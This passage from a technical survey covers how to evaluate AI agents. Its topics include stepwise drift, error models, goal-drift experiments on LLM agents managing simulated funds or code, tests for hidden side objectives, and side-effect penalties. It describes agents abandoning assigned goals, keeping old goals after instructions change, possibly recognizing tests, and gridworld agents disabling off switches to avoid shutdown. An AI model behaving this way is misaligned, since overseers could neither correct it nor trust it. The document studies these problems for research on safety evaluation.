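The gap also appeared late. It was indistinguishable from zero halfway through the runs and only 0.015 at the three-quarter mark. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the chance that the next call would also be outside it rose from about 18% to about 41%, an increase of 22.7 percentage points. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually, with each deviation making another more likely.

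The 22.7 points are too few to explain the worst runs. If only the latest call mattered, an agent that left the path would return to it after 1.7 calls on average. But in Lee's example from the milestone task, the model GLM-4.6 made the same first five calls in a successful run and a failed one. At the sixth call, the failed run tried to fetch a web page. It then made 32 more calls outside the canonical set and never wrote the file. That looks more like a single wrong turn than a gradual drift. The average gap would still grow gradually if each failed run went wrong at a different point.

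Lee found that runs which left the path earlier were no more likely to fail. This is evidence against the first deviation causing the failure, but a later one still could. An agent that is already struggling may also try more tools, which would make the extra calls a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Lee accepts that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both adherence and success.

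### One critical decision

In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe failures that result from one decision. They compared 100 failed runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, with successful runs. In 78 of the failed runs, they found sequences of steps identical to those in successful runs, and about 39% of the steps in the failed runs were valid. In their examples, the two runs are alike until a critical decision. On a task about the drug Tamiflu, for instance, the agent clicked a link to the drug's side effects at that point in the successful run but took a wrong action in the failed one.

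These figures show that failed runs contain a lot of correct work. They don't measure how often one decision caused the failure, since two runs could share a few routine steps and then differ in many ways. The paper focuses on training, where penalizing every step of a failed run also penalizes the correct ones.

The two accounts require different per-step measures. If agents drift gradually, the evidence is spread over many steps, and an evaluator can detect it with a running total, though perhaps only when most of the task is over. If one decision is critical, averaging over steps hides it, because 39 steps of a 40-step run with one wrong choice look normal. The evaluator would have to find the largest deviations and then work out which ones mattered, for example by resampling from just before and just after each one.

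Lee's results also show that runs can deviate from each other without any divergence between policies. The successful and failed runs in each pairing came from the same policy, and the KL divergence between a policy and itself is zero at every step. An evaluator who scores single runs against a standard path would therefore flag even an exact copy of the trusted reference. The evaluator needs to know how much the reference's own runs vary before interpreting a new agent's score.

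Lee suggests using adherence to decide which runs to restart. Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third at the three-quarter mark would raise those runs' success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has run this experiment, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the canonical path as closely as successful runs do.

### If every step can fail independently

In the simplest model of unreliability, every step has the same chance of failure, ε, whatever happened before, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing *T* steps is then (1 − ε)^*T*, as for the machine that never recovers in the section on imitation, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. With an error rate of 0.5% per step, an agent completes 61% of 100-step tasks, 37% of 200-step tasks and 0.7% of 1,000-step tasks.

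Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this model fits METR's measurements of AI agents reasonably well if the length of a task is the time a person needs for it. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks have to be a sixth to a quarter as long, so success falls somewhat faster at first than the model predicts and more slowly later.

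By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this. For example, suppose an agent's error rate is 0.1% per step on half of all tasks and 2% on the other half, its errors are independent, and it never improves during a task. It completes 52% of 100-step tasks. If every task had the same constant error rate, it would complete 27% of 200-step tasks (52% squared). It actually completes 42%, because it has already failed most of the hard tasks by step 100 and fails few of the easy ones afterwards.

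Repeating each task provides better evidence. In this example, the chance that two separate runs of the same 100-step task both succeed is 42%, the same as for one 200-step run, because both cases involve as many chances to fail. If the risk of failure rose during a task, the two short runs would both succeed more often than the long run would.

That comparison assumes a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao tested this with two open reasoning models on a task where a program could check every step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read in the longer version.

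*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, calls independent errors "a useful null model" but not a confirmed law. One counterexample it gives is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was. A sudden collapse after a long period of good work is weak evidence of a hidden goal, because agents with no known second goal collapse too.

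### Separating bias from variance

The independent-error model predicts how often an agent fails but not where its failures lead. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study this by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, and variance is how much its runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

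For example, suppose the purchasing assistant can recommend Birch, Alder or Cedar, and Birch has made the best offer. We can write each recommendation as a 1 for the chosen supplier and a 0 for the other two, and measure distances by squared error, one of the three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried.

| Assistant | Birch (right) | Alder | Cedar | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
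| Usually favours Alder | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1.620 | 0.180 | 10% |
| Usually wrong, either way | 10% | 45% | 45% | 1.215 | 0.585 | 32.5% |
| Occasionally favours Alder | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.020 | 0.180 | 90% |
| Occasionally wrong, either way | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.015 | 0.185 | 92.5% |

The measure separates the first two assistants well, but it hardly distinguishes the last two. If every failure has the same result, error-incoherence is one minus the failure rate. An assistant that favours Alder in one run out of ten therefore looks almost completely incoherent, even though all its failures help Alder. An evaluator looking for side objectives should exclude the successful runs and examine the results of the failures. This would distinguish the last two assistants, because the third's failures all favour Alder, while the fourth's are evenly split.

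Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For programming, they recorded which of a task's tests each solution passed, so they compared outcomes rather than wording.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was not only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent but about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging the answers from several runs reduced variance,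 as statistical theory predicts, but this doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

The paper concludes that advanced systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. The evidence that pursuit of a wrong goal will be less common is thin, because the tasks had clear right answers and the authors believe the models' training objectives matched them. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. The insulin agent in an earlier section, which put saving money ahead of the patient's health, is an example.

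### An assigned goal and a competing one

Goal-drift experiments give an agent one goal and then tempt it towards another, so the evaluator knows in advance which direction of drift to look for. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), the agent manages a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some of the available stocks serve one goal and the rest serve the other. In each simulated quarter, the agent receives new prices and money to invest.

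In one setting, the agent reads news stories and emails that favour the competing goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund about low returns, but none contains a direct order to change its goal. In another setting, the agent has instructions to pursue the competing goal temporarily, for instance to make profits until the fund reaches a certain size, and then to return to cutting emissions. The agent has to notice when to switch back.

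The researchers compare each run with a baseline run of the same model without these pressures, so the undisturbed model serves as the reference. They calculate two scores:

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e),\qquad GD_{\text{inaction}}=\max(0,\ \psi_e-\psi_b)$$

Here *φ* is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal, and *ψ* is the share of its final portfolio that is still in stocks bought for the temporary goal. The subscripts *b* and *e* mark the baseline and evaluation runs. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure in the evaluation run, its action score is 0.2. If stocks bought for the temporary goal make up 5% of its portfolio at the end of the baseline run and 30% at the end of the evaluation run, its inaction score is 0.25.

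Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds. Agents with the profit goal had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 under pressure to cut emissions. The scores were 0.25 to 0.37 when the goals were reversed. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both directions.

That wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. All four models generally drifted more through inaction than through action, and Claude 3.5 Haiku often bought the right stocks while keeping the wrong ones.

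A fund can miss its goal this way even if every purchase is correct. Suppose it holds $100 million in high-emission stocks when the temporary goal ends. If it then invests $5 million a quarter in low-emission stocks for ten quarters and prices stay the same, two thirds of its money will still be in high-emission stocks. An evaluator who checked only the purchases would find nothing wrong. Comparing the fund's actions each quarter with what the reference would do in the same position would reveal the problem, because the reference would sell the high-emission stocks.

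### Why the agents drifted

Distance from the original instructions explained little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message of repeated text, most drift scores fell well below those in the original experiment. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were partly copying their earlier pattern of behaviour. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

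In the random-string experiment, an agent that copies the strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without doing anything for the competing goal. High scores in the main experiments could likewise partly reflect a failure to act. Asking the agents about their goals helps a little to distinguish the two. At the end of most runs in the hardest setting, GPT-4o mini described a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

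In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the current portfolio instead of adding up purchases, so an agent could recover from an early mistake. Under pressure alone, all the newer models had drift scores of about zero for 30 quarters.

The result changed when a newer model took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Most models varied considerably from run to run. In a harder version, where the temporary goal lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others identified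 the right goal and invested new money correctly, but failed to sell the old stocks.

The wording of the instructions accounted for some of this. GPT-5 mini recovered fully when told that the budget included stocks it already held, but not otherwise. It may have interpreted the task differently rather than abandoned it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no agreed criterion for separating goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

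Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where they were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Drift was measured as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. How much drift an agent inherits therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

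### Swapping the two goals

If an agent drifts because it is unreliable, it should drift equally from either of the two goals it might be given. If it prefers one of them, it should drift more readily towards that goal than away from it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*.

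Each agent worked through 12 programming requests under a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule told it to skip a security check to save time, while another told it to always run the check. The researchers tested three pairs of values, with one rule favouring each value in a pair. They ran each rule ten times with comments in the code that argued against it and ten times without them.

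GPT-5 mini drifted most clearly. When its rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, it followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy when their rule told them to export personal data without anonymizing it. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy and told the user that it was exporting the data without anonymizing it. The direction of drift alone doesn't show that it is harmful, since many users would be glad if an agent refused to put passwords in its code.

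The comparison has two weaknesses. The comments for one direction may be more persuasive than those for the other. The scoring can also make an accidental failure look like a preference. When the rule told the agent to write passwords into the code, a program counted the rule as broken if none of the passwords appeared, so an agent that forgot the rule would get the same score as one that chose security. In the experiments without hostile comments, this program found more and more violations over time, but a second model that looked for deliberate violations did not find them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule.

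### Do the failures point the same way?

Together, these studies suggest that an evaluator could test for a side objective without knowing what it is, by running the agent many times on the same task and comparing the failures. The failures should tend towards the same outcome if the agent is pursuing a side objective, and vary more if it is drifting accidentally.

The test can work only if the agent has several ways to fail. In the investment simulation, money that doesn't go into low-emission stocks mostly ends up in high-emission ones, so even random mistakes favour profit. An assistant choosing among suppliers has more ways to fail.

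Suppose the assistant fails in 10 of 100 runs and recommends Alder in all 10. If accidental errors favoured Alder and Cedar equally, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. But if Alder's offer is nearly as good as Birch's, most accidental errors will favour Alder. If the reference recommends Alder in 80% of its failures, the chance of ten out of ten by accident is about 11%. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the assistant's failures with the reference's, but a good reference may produce very few.

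Agents can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to a goal. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs contained only successes or only failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that misunderstands a task will usually misunderstand it again. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between losing a goal and losing track of what the goal refers to. An assistant that has confused Alder's price list with Birch's is still trying to find the cheapest printer, but it will recommend Alder every time.

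Changing the situation can rule out some of these explanations. If the assistant always recommends the first supplier on the list, shuffling the list will move its errors to other suppliers. If it has mixed up two price lists, correcting the labels will stop the errors. If it still favours Alder through all such changes, it has a side objective in the behavioural sense, whatever the cause.

Menon and colleagues had agents maximize profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote their instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. This consistency suggests that the models have a goal of their own, but they may only have been continuing what they had done before. Starting with emissions and switching to profits would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that was only continuing its earlier behavior would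 keep cutting emissions, while one that prefers profits would switch at once.

A goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations is harder to find. Suppose the assistant favours Alder only if the two best offers are within 1% of each other, which happens in one order out of 200. Repeating an ordinary order 1,000 times would reveal nothing. If the evaluator tried 200 different orders once each, there would be a 63% chance of including at least one with such close offers, but a single wrong recommendation would look like an accident. The evaluator would have to notice it and then repeat that order many times. An agent might also behave differently because it recognizes a test, and Menon and colleagues saw signs of such recognition in some of their transcripts.

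Scattered failures don't rule out a side objective either. If an assistant aims only to keep Birch from winning, with no preference between Alder and Cedar, its failures would be split between those two, like those of an assistant that makes random mistakes. Including orders in which Birch's offer is not the best would help distinguish the two assistants, because random mistakes would sometimes favour Birch and the first assistant's failures never would. But the evaluator would have to think to record how often each supplier loses as well as how often it wins.

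## Side-effect penalties: comparing what happens to the world

An evaluator who doesn't know an agent's side objective can't list the outcomes it might affect. Designers have the same problem when they write a reward function. They can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but they can't write a separate penalty for everything it might break on the way. A side-effect penalty avoids the need for such a list, because the agent loses reward whenever the world differs in any way from a comparison world.

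### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how such a penalty can backfire. In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The penalty compares the world with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Since the vase would have broken in that world, the agent takes it off, collects the points, then puts it back on the belt and lets it break.

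In the comparison world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Suppose it would have broken with 15 steps to go, and the agent loses 1 point for each later step on which it is still intact. An agent that rescues the vase and then does nothing finishes with 35 points. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks five steps later, it finishes with 45. Putting the vase back scores higher because the designers rewarded the rescue but forgot to reward keeping the vase intact.

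Krakovna and her co-authors call this offsetting. They attribute it to the baseline, the state of the world that the penalty uses for comparison. The other part of a penalty, the deviation measure, quantifies the difference from that baseline.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works if nothing else changes. In another of the gridworlds, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it, and the agent has to reach a nearby goal square. Eaten sushi can't be restored, so an agent penalized against this baseline takes the dish off the belt, even though it could reach its goal in the same number of steps without touching the dish.

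The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline leads to offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the present step, given everything it has done so far. The agent is then penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, at the step when it earns its reward. From the next step on, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

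The stepwise baseline, however, can miss delayed effects. Just after the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. When the vase later breaks, it also breaks in the comparison world, because that world starts from one step earlier, when the vase was already on the belt. The vase's condition is therefore the same in both worlds at every step.

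The remedy is to simulate the future. An inaction rollout starts from a state and predicts what follows if the agent does nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts from the actual state and the baseline state at every future step, with the usual discounting:

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V(s_k)$$

Here *s*ₖ is the predicted state after *k* steps of doing nothing, and *V* is some measure of what the agent could still achieve from that state. Let *V* be 1 while the agent could still save the vase and 0 afterwards. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, the rollout value is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt and has two steps to save it, the rollout value with γ = 0.99 is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99), or about 0.02. The penalty now uses a difference of 0.98, whereas comparing the two present states would give zero.

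### Relative reachability

An obvious deviation measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. The trouble is that every irreversible change then gets the same maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. Write ρ(*s*, *x*) for how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. Without discounting, ρ is the probability of ever getting there by the best route. With discounting, it also falls with the number of steps needed. If *s* is the actual state and *s*′ the baseline, then

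$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(\rho(s',x)-\rho(s,x),\,0\big)$$

where |*S*| is the number of states. The agent loses β times this amount from its reward, where β is the penalty weight.

A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is based on (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the value rises to (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

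The penalty still isn't proportional to the damage. With a hundred vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds only about 0.001. Breaking the other ninety adds only about 0.001 more in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

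They tested the measures in the two belt worlds and in a box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where taking the shortest path to a goal pushes a box permanently into a corner. The table shows how agents behaved under discounted relative reachability.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Keeps the vase safe | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back | Avoids the corner |
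| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Keeps the vase safe | Avoids the corner |

The simpler measure failed in the box world under all three baselines. Pushing the box the safe way is also irreversible in a strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so both routes receive the same penalty.

These experiments are proofs of concept because they used information that a designer outside the laboratory doesn't have. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and the researchers chose each penalty weight from eight values by looking at the hidden score.

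### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and his co-authors replace the list of states with a list of goals. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could still earn on that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent isn't trying to achieve these goals. It only loses reward for changing how well it could:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

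The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the penalty weight. The denominator keeps the result from depending on whether the goals are scored in points or thousands of points. The rationale is that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers failed to write down.

The purchasing assistant from earlier sections can serve as an example. The table gives invented values for three auxiliary goals.

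| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Ask every supplier for a price | Show Alder the price Birch offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the office stocked with paper | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Buy printers cheaply next year | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Keep suppliers' prices confidential | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Asking for prices incurs no penalty. Showing Alder the rival price changes the attainable values by 13 out of 30. With λ at 0.67, the value in Turner and colleagues' experiments, this lowers the reward by 0.29. If the designers had listed only the paper and next year's printers as goals, the reduction would be 0.10. With the paper alone, it would be zero, and the agent could pass on prices without penalty. Which side objectives the penalty can detect therefore depends on the goals the designers choose.

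Even a long list may miss some side objectives, because the measure depends on what the agent could still do, not on what has happened. If Alder wins one order that should have gone to Birch, but the office can just as easily buy from Birch next month, the attainable value of most future goals barely changes.

The penalty counts increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so penalizing only decreases would not discourage it from resisting shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing increases also makes it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes.

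### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five small worlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. Each auxiliary goal gave every state of the world a random value between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
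|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same, without rollouts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Same, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Same, decreases only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
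| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The off-switch example shows why the rollouts matter. People will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. The goal's value is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing now, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1. If the agent instead simulates doing nothing for several steps, it compares a future in which it is running with one in which it is off, and the difference is 250.

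Krakovna and colleagues found that the starting-state baseline did stop agents from disabling the switch. The results may differ because Krakovna and colleagues tuned their penalty weight. Turner and colleagues' agent with that baseline left the switch alone only when its penalty weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal in these worlds gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Ending the run makes every auxiliary goal worthless, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

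Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world, even though none of them was specifically about crates. This worked because each random goal assigns a value to every state, and a gridworld's state includes the crate's position. If the state description had left out the crate, no number of random goals would have been enough.

### SafeLife

A larger test uses SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. Levels have billions of possible states, and a disturbance in one place can spread unpredictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game as a benchmark that scores agents separately on reward and side effects. The first agents trained on it earned plenty of reward but did a lot of damage.

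In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), the agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The side-effect score is based on green patterns, which the reward ignores. It measures roughly how far the green cells at the end of a run would have to move to match the arrangement they would have had if the agent had never acted.

The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which was learned automatically rather than designed by a person. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the result with ordinary training.

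| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty counted the cells that differed from the start. With it, the agent caused fewer side effects but earned less reward in the last task and in the levels with more green cells, where little moved on its own. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward because it wandered around without building anything.

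The results depended on the choice of auxiliary goal. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random combination of the pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the levels with random new cells but only slightly in the other levels. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many goals at once, which would explain why a single goal can represent the others. These results come from levels on which the agents had trained. With a high penalty weight, the agent stopped moving.

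The side-effect score also depends on a choice about which changes to count. The agent can push crates around, but a run that rearranged every crate and left the green cells alone would get a perfect score.

For language-model agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from other overseers, such as smaller models.

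### Coarse and fine descriptions

All these measures require someone to choose which features of the world count. If every feature counts, any action will register as widespread change, but if only a few count, the measure can miss a side objective that involves the others.

In one example run, the new purchasing assistant shows Birch's price to Alder and then recommends Alder, which had made the best offer anyway. An evaluator compares the result with the old assistant's run on the same order and counts the features that differ. The evaluator also runs the old assistant a second time on that order to see how much ordinary runs vary. The numbers are invented.

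| Description of the world | Features | Differences, new assistant | Differences, old assistant's second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won and what the company paid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus whether a rival saw each supplier's price | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything stored on the company's computers | 10,000 | 612 | 640 |

The coarse description misses the leak. The fine description includes it, but only as one difference among hundreds of changed timestamps, message numbers and log entries, and the honest run looks like the larger departure. The middle description works because someone thought to include confidentiality. Leaving out features can hide a divergence but cannot create one, by the data-processing inequality. An occupancy measure is also a partial description because it leaves out the order of events.

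A badly chosen feature can also reward the wrong behaviour. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for every kilogram of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a tonne of poison and another releases three tonnes of oxygen for the same amount of product, the poisonous reaction scores higher at every positive penalty weight. If the weight is large enough to prevent that reaction, the system shuts down the plant.

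Describing the world in fine detail causes a different problem in chaotic environments. A robot that crosses a room changes the movement of the air and, in principle, the weather months later. A penalty that compares the actual future with the one where the robot stood still would count all these changes. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because a more capable agent can foresee more of them. Usually, either the agent does nothing or the penalty weight is set so low that the agent can do real harm.

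Lindner and colleagues take up Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's suggestion to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Suppose the chance of rain on some day next year is 30% whether or not the robot moves. If the weather in the two futures is effectively independent, it will differ 42% of the time, yet the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is zero. If the robot made a hurricane more likely, the distance would be above zero. This measure is outcome-level divergence with inaction as the reference policy. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way. Like other pooled comparisons, the measure can miss differences in individual cases, just as two loan officers with the same overall approval rate can treat individual applicants in opposite ways.

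### Predicting the effects

A penalty must come before the harm it is meant to prevent, so it requires predicting what each action will lead to. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Attainable utility scales better because a neural network can learn the values for each goal, as in the SafeLife experiments, but those experiments left out the rollouts that detect delayed effects.

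The rollouts are also crude because they assume that the agent takes one action and then stops forever. If a robot jumps over a gap, the rollout leaves out the actions it would take to land properly. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent's current policy continue the simulation. The rollout would then include the landing, but it would also count repairs that an agent might never carry out.

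An evaluator can compare outcomes more easily than a designer can, because a test can run both policies in a copy of the environment and record what happens. The evaluator then has to predict only the effects that appear after the test ends. If a leak led a supplier to stop making good offers a year later, a one-day test would miss it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is a sensible standard of safety for a cleaning robot, but it would make a car on a winding road crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if each action is compared with doing nothing at that moment, the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee over its seats, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. The inaction baseline has the same fault if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed.

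The natural fix is to compare the car's outcomes with those of a policy that stays on the road. Someone has to build that policy, which Lindner and colleagues consider an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. This is less of a problem for an evaluator who already has a trusted reference, such as the older purchasing assistant. The evaluator then uses the reference's outcomes as the baseline, including any caused by its faults.

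### When the task itself changes the world

An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a broken egg is as irreversible as a broken vase, so no deviation measure can use irreversibility to tell them apart. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the penalty weight, β, to make the distinction. Suppose breaking the vase saves time worth 2 points, the omelette is worth 50, and each breakage counts as a deviation of 0.5. Any β between 4 and 100 then protects the vase and permits the omelette. The range is this wide because the rewards are so unequal. Lindner and colleagues warn that it can be very narrow, and that a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

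A penalty also discourages improvements that nobody asked for. If the system at the chemical plant found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage the system from using it. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that separate good effects from bad ones, but they would then have to write down what they value, which they were trying to avoid.

Offsetting is sometimes right, however. If an agent leaves a house to go shopping and wind through the open door will knock over a vase, the agent should close the door. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. The inaction baseline would give it a reason to close the door, but would also give the other agent a reason to return the rescued vase to the belt. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to separate the effects of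 completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the means it used, which it should offset. They have a method only for tasks with a definite goal state.

They also suggest asking a person when the penalty is high, since a person can recognize when a side effect is acceptable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later made a similar suggestion for departures from a reference policy.

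### Judging misalignment by outcomes or by conduct

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) argues that a large difference in outcomes cannot by itself establish misalignment. An aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may try to do harm and fail.

The paper compares judging an AI system by results to judging negligence in hindsight, when a court should ask what the person could have known at the time. Its example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, a test based on consequences would classify the blameless inventor as misaligned, and the test has no cutoff for which later consequences count. Appealing to people's intentions helps only if someone recorded them beforehand, because almost any bad result can pass for unintended afterwards.

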